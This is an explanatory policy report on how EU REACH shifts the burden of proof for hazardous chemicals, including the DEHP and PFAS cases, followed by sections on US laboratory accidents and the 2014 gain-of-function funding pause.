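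## Shifting the burden to industry: hazardous substances under EU REACH

EPA had to build a case against asbestos before restricting it, and companies kept selling it in the meantime. The European Union's REACH regulation (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals), which took effect in June 2007, moved more of this work onto companies.

REACH also splits the decision to restrict a substance into steps. At the mildest step, officials need only show that a substance is hazardous, and companies then have to tell their customers about it. A ban requires much more evidence.

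### No data, no market

A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). The registration describes the substance's properties and uses, and larger volumes require more tests. Without registration, the company may not sell the substance, a principle known as "no data, no market". REACH also covers substances that were already in use, which American law had left alone in 1976. Companies had to register these by 2010, 2013 or 2018, depending mainly on volume.

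Registration does not show that a substance is safe. Companies compile the data themselves, and ECHA examines only some of the files closely. In 2018 it found important safety information missing from about three-quarters of those it examined, although it had picked them because they looked deficient.

Some substances, including polymers and anything below one tonne, do not have to be registered. In November 2026 the European Court of Auditors complained that companies had not registered most PFAS, a group of very persistent chemicals, which left the EU with little information about their dangers. According to onvista's *EU-Behörde schlägt neue Regeln für Ewigkeitschemikalien vor* (2026), the auditors also found that companies largely check their own compliance and that a third of EU countries carry out no inspections.

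After registration, the burden of proof changes from stage to stage:

| Stage | Who has to show what | While the matter is undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | The company supplies data on properties and uses | No sales |
| Candidate List | A member state or ECHA shows that the substance is hazardous enough | Use continues |
| Authorisation | The company shows that it controls the risk, or that the benefits are greater and no suitable alternative exists | Use continues if the company applied on time |
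| Restriction | A member state or ECHA shows an unacceptable risk | Use continues |

So companies carry the burden at only two of the four stages, and at one of those they can keep using the substance while they wait for a decision.

### The Candidate List: duties that start at once

The Candidate List contains "substances of very high concern". A substance qualifies if it causes cancer, damages genes or harms reproduction, or if it persists in the environment and builds up in living things. Other substances qualify if they cause equivalent concern, as many endocrine disruptors do. A member state can propose a substance, and so can ECHA if the European Commission, the EU's executive, asks it to. If there is disagreement, the proposal goes to a committee of member states. If the committee can't agree unanimously, the Commission decides.

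These criteria concern hazard, meaning a substance's ability to cause harm. Risk also depends on how much of it people or wildlife are exposed to. Officials don't have to measure exposure to list a substance, so a listing is much easier to justify than a ban.

The list had 253 entries on 4 February 2026, some covering groups of chemicals (*ECHA adds two hazardous chemicals to the Candidate List*, Debrecen Sun, 2026, reprinting ECHA's announcement). One of the two chemicals added that day was n-hexane, a solvent that harms the body after repeated exposure.

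Listing has automatic consequences. If a listed substance makes up more than 0.1 per cent of an article's weight, suppliers must tell their customers how to use the article safely and tell consumers, if they ask, whether it contains the substance. Manufacturers and importers have six months to notify ECHA. Products containing a listed substance also can't carry the EU's environmental label.

Whether a product exceeds the 0.1 per cent limit depends on what counts as an article. Suppose a 20-kilogram office chair has a 200-gram plastic armrest containing 2 grams of a listed substance. The substance is 1 per cent of the armrest but only 0.01 per cent of the chair. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2015 that the limit applies to each component, so the seller of this chair has to disclose the substance.

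Crossing one of NTIA's thresholds would only have led officials to consider acting. Under REACH, a finding of hazard has an immediate but mild effect, so listing a substance that later proves less dangerous than officials thought does limited damage.

### Authorisation: permission that expires

The Commission moves some listed substances to the Authorisation List, in Annex XIV of REACH. Each entry has a deadline for applying for permission to use the substance and a later sunset date, after which companies may not use it in the EU without that permission. The list reached 59 entries in April 2022.

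A company can apply by showing that it keeps exposure below a level regarded as safe, which is impossible for substances with no known safe level. Otherwise it has to show that the benefits to society outweigh the risks and that no suitable alternative exists. ECHA's committees on risk and on socio-economic effects assess the application, the Commission drafts a decision, and a committee of member states votes on it.

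Permission comes with a review date, and the company must make its case again to continue beyond it.

Authorisation covers the use of a substance in the EU but not imports of finished articles, which leaves a large gap. A factory in Poland may need authorisation to put a listed chemical in vinyl flooring, while an importer can bring in the same flooring from Turkey without authorisation.

### Restriction: the regulator's burden again

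A restriction can close that gap. It limits or bans the manufacture, sale or use of a substance throughout the EU, and it can cover imported articles. The authorities must show an unacceptable risk that needs EU-wide action, and they also consider costs and alternatives. The same two ECHA committees assess the proposal before the Commission and member states decide.

The restrictions in Annex XVII were numbered past 80 by the end of 2025, though lawmakers have deleted some entries. A single restriction can cover many chemicals. The Brussels Times' *EU to tighten restrictions on hundreds of hazardous chemicals under updated plan* reports that 11 restrictions adopted since 2022 together cover hundreds of substances.

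### DEHP: from the first list to the shop shelf

DEHP is a phthalate, one of a family of chemicals that make PVC plastic flexible. Manufacturers have used it in flooring, cables, shoes and blood bags. It harms the development of the male reproductive system in animals, and the EU had restricted it in toys before REACH existed.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 1999 | Emergency ban on six phthalates, including DEHP, in products for children under three to put in their mouths |
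| January 2007 | Limit of 0.1 per cent in all toys and childcare articles |
| 28 October 2008 | DEHP joins the first Candidate List, of 15 substances |
| February 2011 | DEHP joins the Authorisation List |
| 21 August 2013 | Deadline for applications to continue using it |
| 21 February 2015 | Sunset date |
| December 2018 | The Commission adopts a restriction on four phthalates in most consumer articles |
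| 7 July 2020 | The restriction takes effect |

The sunset date came more than six years after the listing, and the wider restriction more than five years after that. Some use continued in Europe even after the sunset date. Three companies that recycled old PVC containing DEHP had applied for authorisation on time and could continue while they waited for a decision. The Commission authorised them in June 2016, 16 months after the sunset date.

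Denmark had already tried to close the gap for imported articles in 2011, when it proposed restricting DEHP and three similar phthalates in consumer goods. ECHA's risk committee rejected the proposal in 2012 because measurements did not show a current risk to people, and because it expected the authorisation requirement to reduce exposure further. ECHA and Denmark tried again in 2016 with newer urine measurements from mothers and children, and the committee agreed. The five-year delay was partly because officials had relied on an authorisation requirement that did not cover imports.

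The 2020 restriction still exempts some articles, including medical devices, for which the sunset date is now July 2030, and old vinyl floors will remain in homes after that date.

### Late decisions favour the applicant

The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, found in the October 2024 *Recommendation on the risk management of dangerous chemical substances* that the Commission was taking far longer than the law allows to decide on authorisations. Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman questions European Commission on its risk management* quotes environmental campaigners' figures for delays at other stages.

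| Stage | Time taken |
|---|---|
| Commission drafts a decision on an application, after the committees' opinions | 14.5 months on average (legal limit: 3) |
| Final decision on an application, after the same opinions | Up to 12 months in some cases, up to 54 in others |
| Commission introduces a restriction | 19 months (median, campaigners' figure) |
| Commission adds a substance to the Authorisation List | 23 months (median, campaigners' figure) |

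The Commission told the Ombudsman that three months was unrealistic. It had received large batches of applications, two of its departments had to agree on each decision, and some applications lacked information, for instance about alternatives. Member states also disagreed among themselves.

The Ombudsman accepted that applications could be complex, but replied that the Commission should quickly refuse any that left serious uncertainty. EU courts had already annulled two authorisations on similar grounds. In one case, the applicant had not provided enough information about the risk. In the other, the Commission had not properly considered evidence that alternatives existed.

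The applicant bears the burden of proof but may use the substance until the Commission decides, so a company with a weak application benefits from delay. The Ombudsman inspected 12 files and could not rule out that some companies were applying with insufficient information in order to gain time.

In its reply, the Commission denied being lenient. It said ECHA's committees had supported almost all the applications processed so far, and that companies might sue if it refused applications the committees had backed. These constraints suggest that the Commission could not fix the problem alone, and that the committees would need to identify inadequate applications earlier, as the Ombudsman had proposed.

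The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the risk management of dangerous chemical substances*, which closed the inquiry in June 2025, maintained the finding of maladministration. The Commission had agreed to publish fuller records of the member states' meetings but had offered no clear plan to reduce the delays. The safety conditions attached to an authorisation apply only once the Commission grants it. Besides speeding up decisions, the EU could apply a standard set of interim conditions from the sunset date, which would reduce both the harm from a delay and the incentive to cause one.

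The Commission also said that authorisation had proved too burdensome for widely used substances, and that it was now more cautious about adding to the list. It thought restrictions might be simpler because companies don't have to apply individually. Using restrictions instead would return more of the burden of proof to the authorities.

### Does listing make companies switch?

Listing a substance could persuade companies to replace it even without a ban, because customers may avoid it once they know about it and manufacturers may want to switch before they need an authorisation. But there is little evidence that listing alone has this effect. European manufacturers, for example, were already replacing DEHP before it was listed in 2008, so a later fall in its use does not show what the listing achieved. Manufacturers also have less reason to switch early if the Commission rarely moves substances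 to the authorisation list.

A company that does switch may choose a substance that is just as harmful. The easiest replacement is often a close chemical relative, because it works in the same product and machinery, and fewer studies may have found it harmful. AIHA (2026), an American association of workplace health specialists, notes that ECHA calls this "regrettable substitution".

Bisphenols are a good example. ECHA listed bisphenol A, which disturbs hormones, in January 2017, and the EU restricted its use in heat-sensitive paper for till receipts from January 2020. Many paper manufacturers switched to bisphenol S, which ECHA listed in January 2023 because it also harms reproduction and disturbs hormones. Bisphenol AF was the other substance ECHA listed in February 2026, but it has different main uses and is not simply another replacement in receipt paper.

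A similar replacement is not always a bad one. Many companies replaced DEHP with DINP, a larger phthalate, and in 2018 ECHA's risk committee concluded that DINP did not warrant classification as harmful to reproduction.

### Restricting a whole group: PFAS

Regulators can respond to regrettable substitution by treating similar chemicals as a group. The largest such attempt covers PFAS, which resist water, grease and heat and are found in products from frying pans to semiconductors. The European Commission's *PFAS pollution* acknowledges that restrictions on individual PFAS have often led companies to use other hazardous chemicals.

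In January 2023, Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden proposed restricting nearly all PFAS. The proposal covers any substance with at least one fully fluorinated carbon atom of two specified types, apart from a few subgroups that break down completely. Mondaq's *RAC And Draft SEAC Opinions Support REACH PFAS Restriction With Targeted Derogations* (2026) reports that more than 10,000 substances meet this definition. No regulator could assess so many individually in a reasonable time.

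The proposal's main argument is that PFAS persist, so continued releases keep increasing the amount in the environment, and nobody can easily remove it if evidence of harm appears later. The proposal therefore does not depend on proof that each substance is toxic. Persistence is a good reason to act before toxicity studies are complete, but a weaker one for some PFAS. The risk committee found only limited evidence that fluoropolymers, a family of PFAS plastics, are mobile or toxic, or that they build up in the body. It still counted them as a concern because making and disposing of them releases other PFAS.

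Grouping has not made the procedure quick:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 2021 | The five countries announce that they intend to propose a restriction |
| January 2023 | They submit the proposal |
| March to September 2023 | Public consultation |
| 2 March 2026 | The risk committee adopts its final opinion |
| 10 March 2026 | The socio-economic committee agrees a draft |
| 19 November 2026 | The socio-economic committee adopts its final opinion |
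| Early 2027 | Expected proposal from the Commission |

REACH gives the two committees nine and 12 months to deliver their opinions. On the PFAS restriction, they took about 35 and 44 months from the start of the consultation, which drew more than 5,600 comments. Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction* puts the formal evaluation at almost five and a half years from the July 2021 announcement.

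The committees support a ban with exemptions. Companies would normally have 18 months to stop using PFAS, but 6.5 or 13.5 years for some uses, according to Greenberg Traurig's *EU-Wide PFAS Restrictions Move Forward Under REACH* (2026). If the restriction entered into force at the end of 2027, the longest exemptions would last until mid-2041.

The socio-economic committee did not assess eight sectors in detail, including military uses, printing and some medical uses. It recommended a temporary exemption for all uses in those sectors until they are evaluated. The ban would therefore apply to a PFAS without separate proof that it is harmful, but a use would still be allowed by default where evidence about it is missing. The exemption might last a long time if nobody has a reason to finish the evaluation. *ECHA experts back EU-wide restriction of PFAS “forever chemicals”* (2026), by the EEB,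 a federation of environmental groups, calls for few exemptions with strict time limits.

The exemptions will largely determine how much the ban achieves. Mondaq's *ECHA Committees Advance Broad PFAS Restriction Under REACH* (2026) reports the risk committee's estimate that a comprehensive restriction could cut PFAS emissions by about 96 per cent over 30 years, and its warning that exempted uses would continue to release PFAS.

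A group can also be too broad to be useful. The Commission's 2026 list of planned restrictions replaced an entry for "PVC and its additives" with narrower groups, according to *Updated REACH Restrictions Roadmap brings Regulatory Clarity for PVC in Europe* (Szombathy, 2026). Grouping by chemical structure also can't prevent a switch to a different kind of chemical. In the 1990s, some American makers of brake-cleaning sprays replaced chlorinated solvents with mixtures containing n-hexane, and car mechanics in California developed nerve damage. Hexane contains no chlorine, so a group based on the structure of chlorinated solvents would not have included it.

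### Industry's objections

Companies often object that REACH treats a hazard as if it were a risk. A dangerous substance sealed inside a machine may harm nobody, yet it can appear on the same list as one that people swallow. Recent findings from the EU's food safety authority give this argument some support. The authority found that 23 substances of very high concern are still legal in plastics that touch food, and concluded that only the approval for melamine needed a review. In *How long will substances of very high concern still be allowed* (2026), the campaign group CHEM Trust objects to their continued use.

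The objection is much weaker against the Candidate List than against a ban, because listing mainly requires companies to provide information. REACH does take exposure into account at the later stages. A company can obtain authorisation by showing that it controls the risk, and a restriction requires evidence of risk.

Cost is a stronger objection when the measure is a broad ban. The European pharmaceutical industry federation warned that companies would move production abroad unless medicines received clear and lasting exemptions from the PFAS restriction, according to Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026). The Commission estimates that PFAS pollution at current levels would cost society €440 billion by 2050, and that reducing releases at the source could save €110 billion. Those figures support action against PFAS in general, but they don't show that a ban is worthwhile for a particular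 medicine or machine part. That depends on the alternatives, which companies usually know most about.

Companies also complain of uncertainty, and campaigners partly agree. A company waiting years for an authorisation doesn't know whether to invest in a replacement, and one that has already paid for a replacement may have to compete with companies that haven't. The Ombudsman noted that the delays could harm businesses as well as public health.

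### The abandoned revision

In 2020 the Commission promised to revise REACH. HuffPost's *La Comisión Europea entierra a la reforma de los químicos peligrosos* lists some of the aims, including regulating more chemicals in groups and dealing with exposure to several substances at once. The Commission postponed the proposal repeatedly, and in September 2025 its internal quality-control body, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, rejected a first version. On 27 April 2026 the environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, told the European Parliament that the Commission would not issue a proposal.

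Industry had argued that a broad revision would raise costs when companies already faced expensive energy and Chinese competition. Some of REACH's defenders were also wary. A ClientEarth lawyer quoted in Digi24's *Comisia Europeană vrea să modifice legislația europeană privind siguranța chimicalelor eludând Parlamentul* said that a full revision risked dismantling the law because the subject had become so political. In El Español's *Europa aparca su gran reforma de los químicos* (2026), the Spanish campaigner Carlos de Prada criticises the decision, seeing a loss of ambition and growing business influence. He also complains that more than ten years can pass between identifying a dangerous substance and restricting it. For DEHP, nearly 12 years passed between its listing and the 2020 restriction.

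REACH remains in force, and the Commission plans to amend its annexes with the approval of member states, a route that largely bypasses the Parliament. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026), this route rules out compulsory registration of polymers and changes to the authorisation procedure. The Commission could still require more data on substances that companies make in small volumes.

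## Laboratory accidents as triggers

Restricting a substance under REACH usually takes years, but a laboratory accident can lead to restrictions within days. In June 2014 the CDC closed one of its own laboratories three days after a scientist there noticed that colleagues might have been exposed to live anthrax. The CDC acted in response to this single accident, without any indicator having crossed a threshold.

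### What US laboratories have to report

American laboratories must register with the Federal Select Agent Program to keep select agents, the pathogens and toxins on a federal list that includes anthrax, Ebola virus and ricin. The CDC and the Department of Agriculture run the program together. It had 230 registered organisations at the end of 2024. It inspects them and can suspend or revoke their registrations.

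Anyone who holds a select agent must immediately report a theft, a loss or a release. A loss means the laboratory can't account for some material. A release means the agent escaped its containment equipment, or someone may have come into contact with it at work. The duty also applies to hospital laboratories that find a select agent in a patient's sample. The figures for 2018 and 2019 come from official reports to Congress published by Judicial Watch, an advocacy group.

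| Year | Releases | Losses | Illnesses from releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 193 | – | – |
| 2019 | 219 | 13 | 0 |
| 2023 | 215 | 8 | 1 worker |
| 2024 | 273 | 9 | 0 |

The 2024 total overstates the danger. Unregistered laboratories, such as those in hospitals, sent 190 of the 273 release reports. In 42 cases the programme agreed that there had been little or no risk of exposure. Eight of the nine losses were record-keeping errors, and the laboratory recovered the missing material in the ninth. A count can also rise because staff report more conscientiously, which would make it a poor basis for a threshold. The programme instead suspends a registration when a breach of the rules endangers people, animals or plants.

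The duty doesn't cover pathogens outside the list. In 2009 a University of Chicago geneticist died after working with a weakened strain of plague that was exempt. In 2012 a young researcher at a veterans' hospital in San Francisco died of an infection with the meningitis bacteria he studied, which were not on the list. The programme can therefore correctly say that no laboratory worker has died from work with select agents in regulated laboratories since the programme began in 2003.

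Other US rules cover some of the gap. For example, employers must record many workplace injuries, and institutions with federal research funding must report certain accidents involving genetically modified organisms. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, proposes in its *Request for Comment* (2026) to extend this reporting requirement to all biohazards.

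Canada's reporting duty is broader and covers every laboratory licensed to work with human pathogens. *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins* (Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024) counts 928 reported events from 2016 to 2022, of which 361 were confirmed exposures. *Affected Persons in Laboratory Exposures to Human Pathogens and Toxins in Canada* (Tran, Abalos and colleagues, 2026) reports that 96.6 per cent of the 1,058 people affected between 2016 and 2024 did not become infected, which means about 36 did. The United States has no system that can produce a comparable national figure.

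### Three events in the summer of 2014

On 5 June 2014, scientists in a CDC laboratory in Atlanta treated samples of anthrax and other bacteria to kill them. Over the next week they moved the samples to laboratories with weaker protection. On 13 June one of the scientists found anthrax growing on a test plate that should have been sterile.

Staff discovered live anthrax on the plates by luck. According to the CDC (2014) report, a scientist had planned to destroy the plates a week earlier but had trouble opening the steriliser's door. CDC recommended antibiotics for 81 staff, though it later concluded that only about half had been at any possible risk. Nobody fell ill, and later tests suggested that live anthrax had very probably not reached anyone.

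The same laboratory had mistakenly sent live anthrax to two other laboratories in 2006. It introduced new checks afterwards, but they covered a different kind of sample, and staff did not apply them in 2014.

The second event began on 17 January 2014, when a scientist in CDC's influenza laboratory accidentally contaminated a mild bird flu virus with H5N1, a strain that can kill people. According to CDC's *Report on the Inadvertent Cross-Contamination and Shipment of a Laboratory Specimen* (2014), the laboratory sent some of the contaminated virus in March to a Department of Agriculture poultry laboratory, where chickens died unexpectedly. The poultry laboratory identified H5N1 and told the CDC team leader on 23 May. The CDC team confirmed it the same day.

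CDC's senior leaders heard about the accident 47 days later. The team leader told the branch chief on 23 June, after a second CDC team had asked about odd results, and told the division director on 2 July. The division reported the event on 9 July. The team leader had thought no report was needed because the virus had never left high-security laboratories, and the official guidance did not list an unauthorised transfer as a reportable release. CDC blamed poor judgement as well as the unclear rules. A duty to report accidents depends on how staff classify them, and here the team that made the mistake was also the first to classify it.

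On 1 July, workers clearing a storage room used by FDA laboratories on the NIH campus in Maryland found six vials labelled as smallpox virus among 327 old vials (FDA, 2016). An international agreement allows only two laboratories, one in Atlanta and one in Russia, to keep smallpox. CIDRAP's *Panel's smallpox sample probe yields policy recommendations, lingering questions* reports that the vials had sat unnoticed for more than four decades and that investigators could not establish who had brought them. Reporting rules can't help with such material while nobody knows it exists. The Scientist's *Smallpox Kerfuffle Reveals Biosecurity Problems* explains that neither the NIH nor the FDA had made any one person fully responsible for the room.

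| | Anthrax | H5N1 | Smallpox vials |
|---|---|---|---|
| First warning | 2006: similar mistake in the same laboratory | 23 May 2014: poultry laboratory tells CDC's team | 1 July 2014: discovery |
| Recognised signal | 13 June 2014 | 9 July 2014 | 1 July 2014 |
| Decision | 16 June: laboratory closed | By 11 July: laboratory closed | Early July: vials secured |
| Restriction in force | At once | At once | At once |
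| End of exposure | Mid-June, when staff recovered the samples | 23 June, when staff had destroyed or secured the samples | 7 July, when the vials reached CDC |

In the H5N1 case, exposure ended 16 days before the regulator learned of it, so closing the laboratory could only prevent another accident. This is usually true of restrictions that follow accidents, and it makes them hard to judge, because the next accident might not have happened even without the restriction.

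### The halt on transfers

On 11 July CDC's director, Tom Frieden, stopped all biological material from leaving any CDC laboratory at biosafety level 3 or 4, the two highest levels of containment. The order went well beyond the two laboratories at fault. In *Review of CDC Anthrax Lab Incident*, Frieden told Congress that CDC had corrected earlier mistakes one at a time without dealing with the wider pattern. CDC knew of five such incidents since 2006, involving at least three of its laboratories, which supports his account.

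The halt on transfers would end for each laboratory once it had fixed its procedures and a working group, led by a scientist with no connection to the incidents, had reviewed and cleared it. Russ (2014) reported in *CDC resumes tuberculosis lab transfers halted after anthrax mishap* that the tuberculosis laboratory was the first to pass, on 24 July. That laboratory had processed more than 500 specimens from around the country the year before, so a long halt could have affected patients. The others stayed on hold, and the CDC (2014) said on 15 August that the halt would continue until each had passed its review.

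The halt had a downside for public health. AVMA's *Surveillance, diagnostics unaffected by lab closures* (2014) quotes a CDC spokesman who said the halt had stopped deliveries to state laboratories of testing materials they would need in a biological or chemical emergency.

CDC also appointed a director of laboratory safety and set up an outside advisory group. In August, according to a later CDC account, the White House urged every federal agency that worked with infectious agents to hold a "safety stand-down", which included searching its premises for unregistered material. In October the government paused funding for certain virus experiments.

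### What followed other accidents

Janet Parker, a medical photographer, worked above a smallpox laboratory at the University of Birmingham. She caught the disease in August 1978 and died the following month. The laboratory closed, and in 1981 Britain began requiring laboratories to notify the authorities before working with the most dangerous pathogens. The World Health Organization, which was already trying to reduce the number of laboratories holding smallpox, persuaded the remaining ones to destroy their stocks or send them to the United States or the Soviet Union. Nobody proved how the virus had reached Parker, and a court acquitted the university of breaking safety law. In 1966 an outbreak of a milder form of smallpox had started with another photographer at the same medical school, and apparently no formal inquiry followed.

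The coronavirus that causes SARS spread to more than two dozen countries in 2003 and escaped from laboratories after the epidemic ended. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* lists one case in Singapore, one in Taiwan and four in China, and dates them all to 2003, but the Chinese infections, at an institute in Beijing, came in early 2004. Two of the Beijing researchers started an outbreak that infected seven people outside the laboratory and killed one, a researcher's mother. The authorities closed the laboratories concerned. China issued national laboratory rules in November 2004, and Singapore passed a law on biological agents in 2005.

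In July 2019, after an inspection, CDC ordered the army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland, to stop work with select agents because of problems with its waste-water treatment and its staff's compliance with safety procedures. In this case, monitoring led to a restriction before the problems had caused any illness or other known harm. The institute resumed some work in November and the rest the following spring.

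The newest cases are harder to assess. In November 2025 a worker at NIH's Rocky Mountain Laboratories in Montana may have been exposed to Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever, which can be fatal. An infected monkey bit the worker, according to The Western Journal's *Infected Lab Monkey Bites Government Employee in the US*, which relays a Politico report. In a statement quoted in tdefender's *Experts Warn Lab Leaks ‘Surprisingly Common’ After NIH Confirms Possible Exposure*, NIH said that "no actual exposure or transmission had occurred". A Montana senator asked for an investigation in May 2026. Russian officials deny that a laboratory accident killed Daria Shipilova, who worked at a plague laboratory in Siberia, but Young (2026) reports in *Russia’s plague lab mystery* that they have not given a cause of death.

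| Accident or finding | Known harm | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Birmingham, 1966 | Outbreak of mild smallpox | Apparently nothing |
| Birmingham, 1978 | One death, one other infection | Local closure, national rules, fewer smallpox stocks worldwide |
| Singapore, 2003 | One infection | Local closure, then a national law |
| Taiwan, 2003 | One infection | Local closure |
| Beijing, 2004 | One death, about ten other infections | Local closure, then national rules |
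| Chicago, 2009 | One death | No national restriction |
| San Francisco, 2012 | One death | Citations for breaking workplace safety rules |
| CDC, 2014 | None | Local closures, a halt across CDC, checks across government |
| NIH campus, 2014 | None | Vials secured, checks across government |
| Fort Detrick, 2019 | None | Local closure |
| Montana, 2025 | None | A senator's request for an investigation |

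### How often a restriction follows

A list of famous accidents exaggerates how often regulators act. The select agent programme's records give a better idea. In 2024 registered organisations reported 83 releases, and the programme suspended or revoked no registrations, though one organisation entered a voluntary plan of corrections. If 2024 was a typical year, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/83, or 3.6 per cent, on the chance that a reported release leads to a suspension. This calculation excludes 190 reports from unregistered laboratories, which had no registration to lose.

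Most laboratory releases are minor. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* cites 639 US release reports from 2004 to 2010. Eleven involved an infection, and none involved a death or further spread.

Published collections contain more serious accidents. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* cites a study that found 309 incidents worldwide between 2000 and 2021, eight of them fatal. Six of the 309, or 2 per cent, were SARS infections, and all six were followed by a closure. Other incidents in the collection probably led to closures too, so the share followed by a closure is probably higher than 2 per cent. The study was not designed to record what regulators did, so it cannot be used to calculate an upper limit.

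*High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, which lists 71 incidents, has the same limitation. It also warns that no such list is complete, partly because the case studies used to compile them depend on people reporting their own accidents. *A Review of Laboratory-Acquired Infections in the Asia-Pacific* notes that even when an infection is discovered, its cause often remains unknown. None of these sources can count the laboratories that stopped work for a month to fix a problem without announcing it.

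The available figures suggest that official restrictions follow only a few per cent of reported releases in the United States. The share could be much larger for serious accidents worldwide.

### Does prominence matter more than severity?

The American cases seem to support the claim that publicity drives restrictions more than harm does. The deaths in 2009 and 2012 led to no national halt, while the 2014 events led to checks across the federal government even though they made nobody ill. CDC's anthrax laboratory offers a closer comparison because it made similar mistakes in 2006 and 2014. When it sent live anthrax to two other laboratories in 2006, the response was new paperwork. After the 2014 mistake, which probably exposed nobody, all of CDC's high-containment laboratories had to stop transfers.

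The most extreme example is a 1979 accident in the Soviet Union, when anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the government did not admit the military's responsibility until 1992. No public inquiry or new safety law followed at the time. But the plant was part of a secret weapons programme, so the case is weak evidence about how ordinary regulators behave.

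The order of events in 2014 makes the claim less convincing. CDC closed the anthrax laboratory on 16 June, three days before it told the public, so news coverage can't explain that decision. The wider halt came after weeks of coverage and five days before Frieden appeared in Congress. But it also came two days after he learned of the H5N1 lapse, which PBS reported had distressed him most. A third serious problem within a month is a good reason to suspect a general failure, even without attention from the press or Congress.

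Severity seems to matter more once an infection spreads outside the laboratory. In Birmingham and Beijing, people who did not work with the pathogen died, and national rules followed. Those accidents were also front-page news, so they don't show whether severity or publicity led to the rules. Testing this would require a sample of accidents chosen regardless of how well known they were, and a count of news reports published before each decision, because a shutdown itself generates coverage.

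The evidence supports a narrower conclusion, that restrictions on a whole agency or country have usually followed accidents the public knew about, although a single laboratory may close over a private report. This gives scientists a reason to keep quiet about accidents. Frieden told Congress that more reports could be a sign of a better safety culture, but staff who expect a report to shut down their colleagues' work may not see reporting that way.

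Regulators can reduce this incentive by penalising concealment more heavily than accidents. In 2006 a researcher caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, in a Texas A&M University laboratory, and the university failed to report it. After a campaign group uncovered the case the following year, CDC suspended all of the university's work with select agents, and the university later paid a $1 million fine.

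## Defining, exempting and ending a pause: gain-of-function research since 2014

The laboratory accidents of 2014 led the White House to restrict a type of research that had caused none of them. On 17 October it stopped new federal funding for experiments that might make certain viruses more dangerous. Officials expected the pause to last less than a year, but it lasted 38 months.

In biology, an organism gains a function when a change gives it a new or stronger ability. Altering bacteria to produce insulin is an uncontroversial example. The policy debate concerns the small part of gain-of-function research that makes a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. Scientists who do this work want to learn which natural viruses could start a pandemic and to prepare vaccines and drugs in advance. Critics fear that a modified virus might escape or that somebody might misuse the published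 results.

### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it but rarely passed from one person to another. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government on research that others could misuse, recommended that the journals publishing the two studies leave out important details. The board accepted revised versions in March 2012, and both papers appeared by the end of June.

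By then the experiments were finished, partly with NIH money. Withholding a paper could keep the results from some readers, but only a funding decision could have prevented the work.

Flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day halt to such experiments in January 2012, but it lasted a year. Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* reports that the government published new rules for H5N1 and other dangerous pathogens in February 2013, a month after the halt ended.

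### What the 2014 pause covered

The pause the U.S. Government (2014) announced covered influenza viruses and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. It applied to projects that officials could "reasonably" expect to make one of these viruses more harmful to mammals, or better at spreading between them through the air. Scientists could still test natural viruses. They could also continue computer modelling and work on isolated genes that did not produce live virus, according to answers the U.S. Government (2014) published in November.

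The pause's reach depended on the source and type of funding. Agencies would not fund new projects, and they told contractors to stop, since under a contract the government is buying the research. They only asked scientists with existing grants and laboratories with private money to stop voluntarily. The request had more force for grant holders than "voluntarily" suggests, because NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) also ruled out continuation funding, and NIH usually pays grants in yearly instalments.

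Officials had no similar control over private laboratories. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) explains that no general federal law on laboratory safety carries enforceable penalties, though the select agent rules are a partial exception.

| Date | Gain-of-function research |
|---|---|
| First warning | September 2011: Fouchier describes his results at a conference |
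| Recognised signal | December 2011: the advisory board objects to full publication |
| Decision | 17 October 2014 |
| Restriction in force | At once for new funding and contracts, later for some grants |
| End of exposure | Not reached, since exempted and private work could continue |

The harm in this case was a possible pandemic, so officials could not set a threshold in cases or deaths. They had to define the restricted activity by what an experiment might produce, which meant predicting its result.

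### Eighteen projects, then 21, with ten exemptions

NIH first identified 18 projects that the pause might cover and asked the scientists in charge to check whether it did. *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research* (Shea, 2014) describes them as grants or contracts at 14 or more institutions. The NIH institute that funded most of this work had issued 1,008 grants in the 2013 budget year, so the pause affected a small part of its research.

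In December 2017, Francis Collins, then NIH's director, said that the pause had halted 21 projects and that NIH had exempted ten of them, five on flu and five on MERS, which would leave 11 on hold. The earlier list of 18 was provisional, and NIH had warned that the number could change as it discussed the experiments with the scientists. Some projects may have been dropped from the list as others were added, so the 21 may not have included all of the original 18.

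To get an exemption, a scientist first contacted the official who managed the grant or contract. Agency staff decided whether the pause covered the experiment and, if it did, whether the work might be "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security". If so, the head of the agency made the final decision in writing.

Surprisingly, nearly half the projects passed this demanding test, partly because the definition covered mammals, including mice. MERS does not readily infect ordinary mice, so researchers adapted the virus to them to test vaccines and treatments. This made the virus more harmful to mice, but not necessarily to people. A definition limited to human disease would have needed fewer exemptions, but officials would have had to judge what each animal result meant for humans.

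The agency that had chosen to fund a project also decided whether to exempt it from the pause. The agency understood the science well but had an interest in seeing the work completed.

### Why the pause lasted 38 months

The government had allowed six months for the advisory board to make recommendations and three more to write a policy, but each stage took about 19 months.

NIH commissioned a risk assessment from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which finished it in April 2016. Gryphon mostly compared modified viruses with natural ones, because it had too little data on laboratory accidents to estimate how often a virus would escape. It found that some modifications could raise the risk of a pandemic considerably, while many others would add little.

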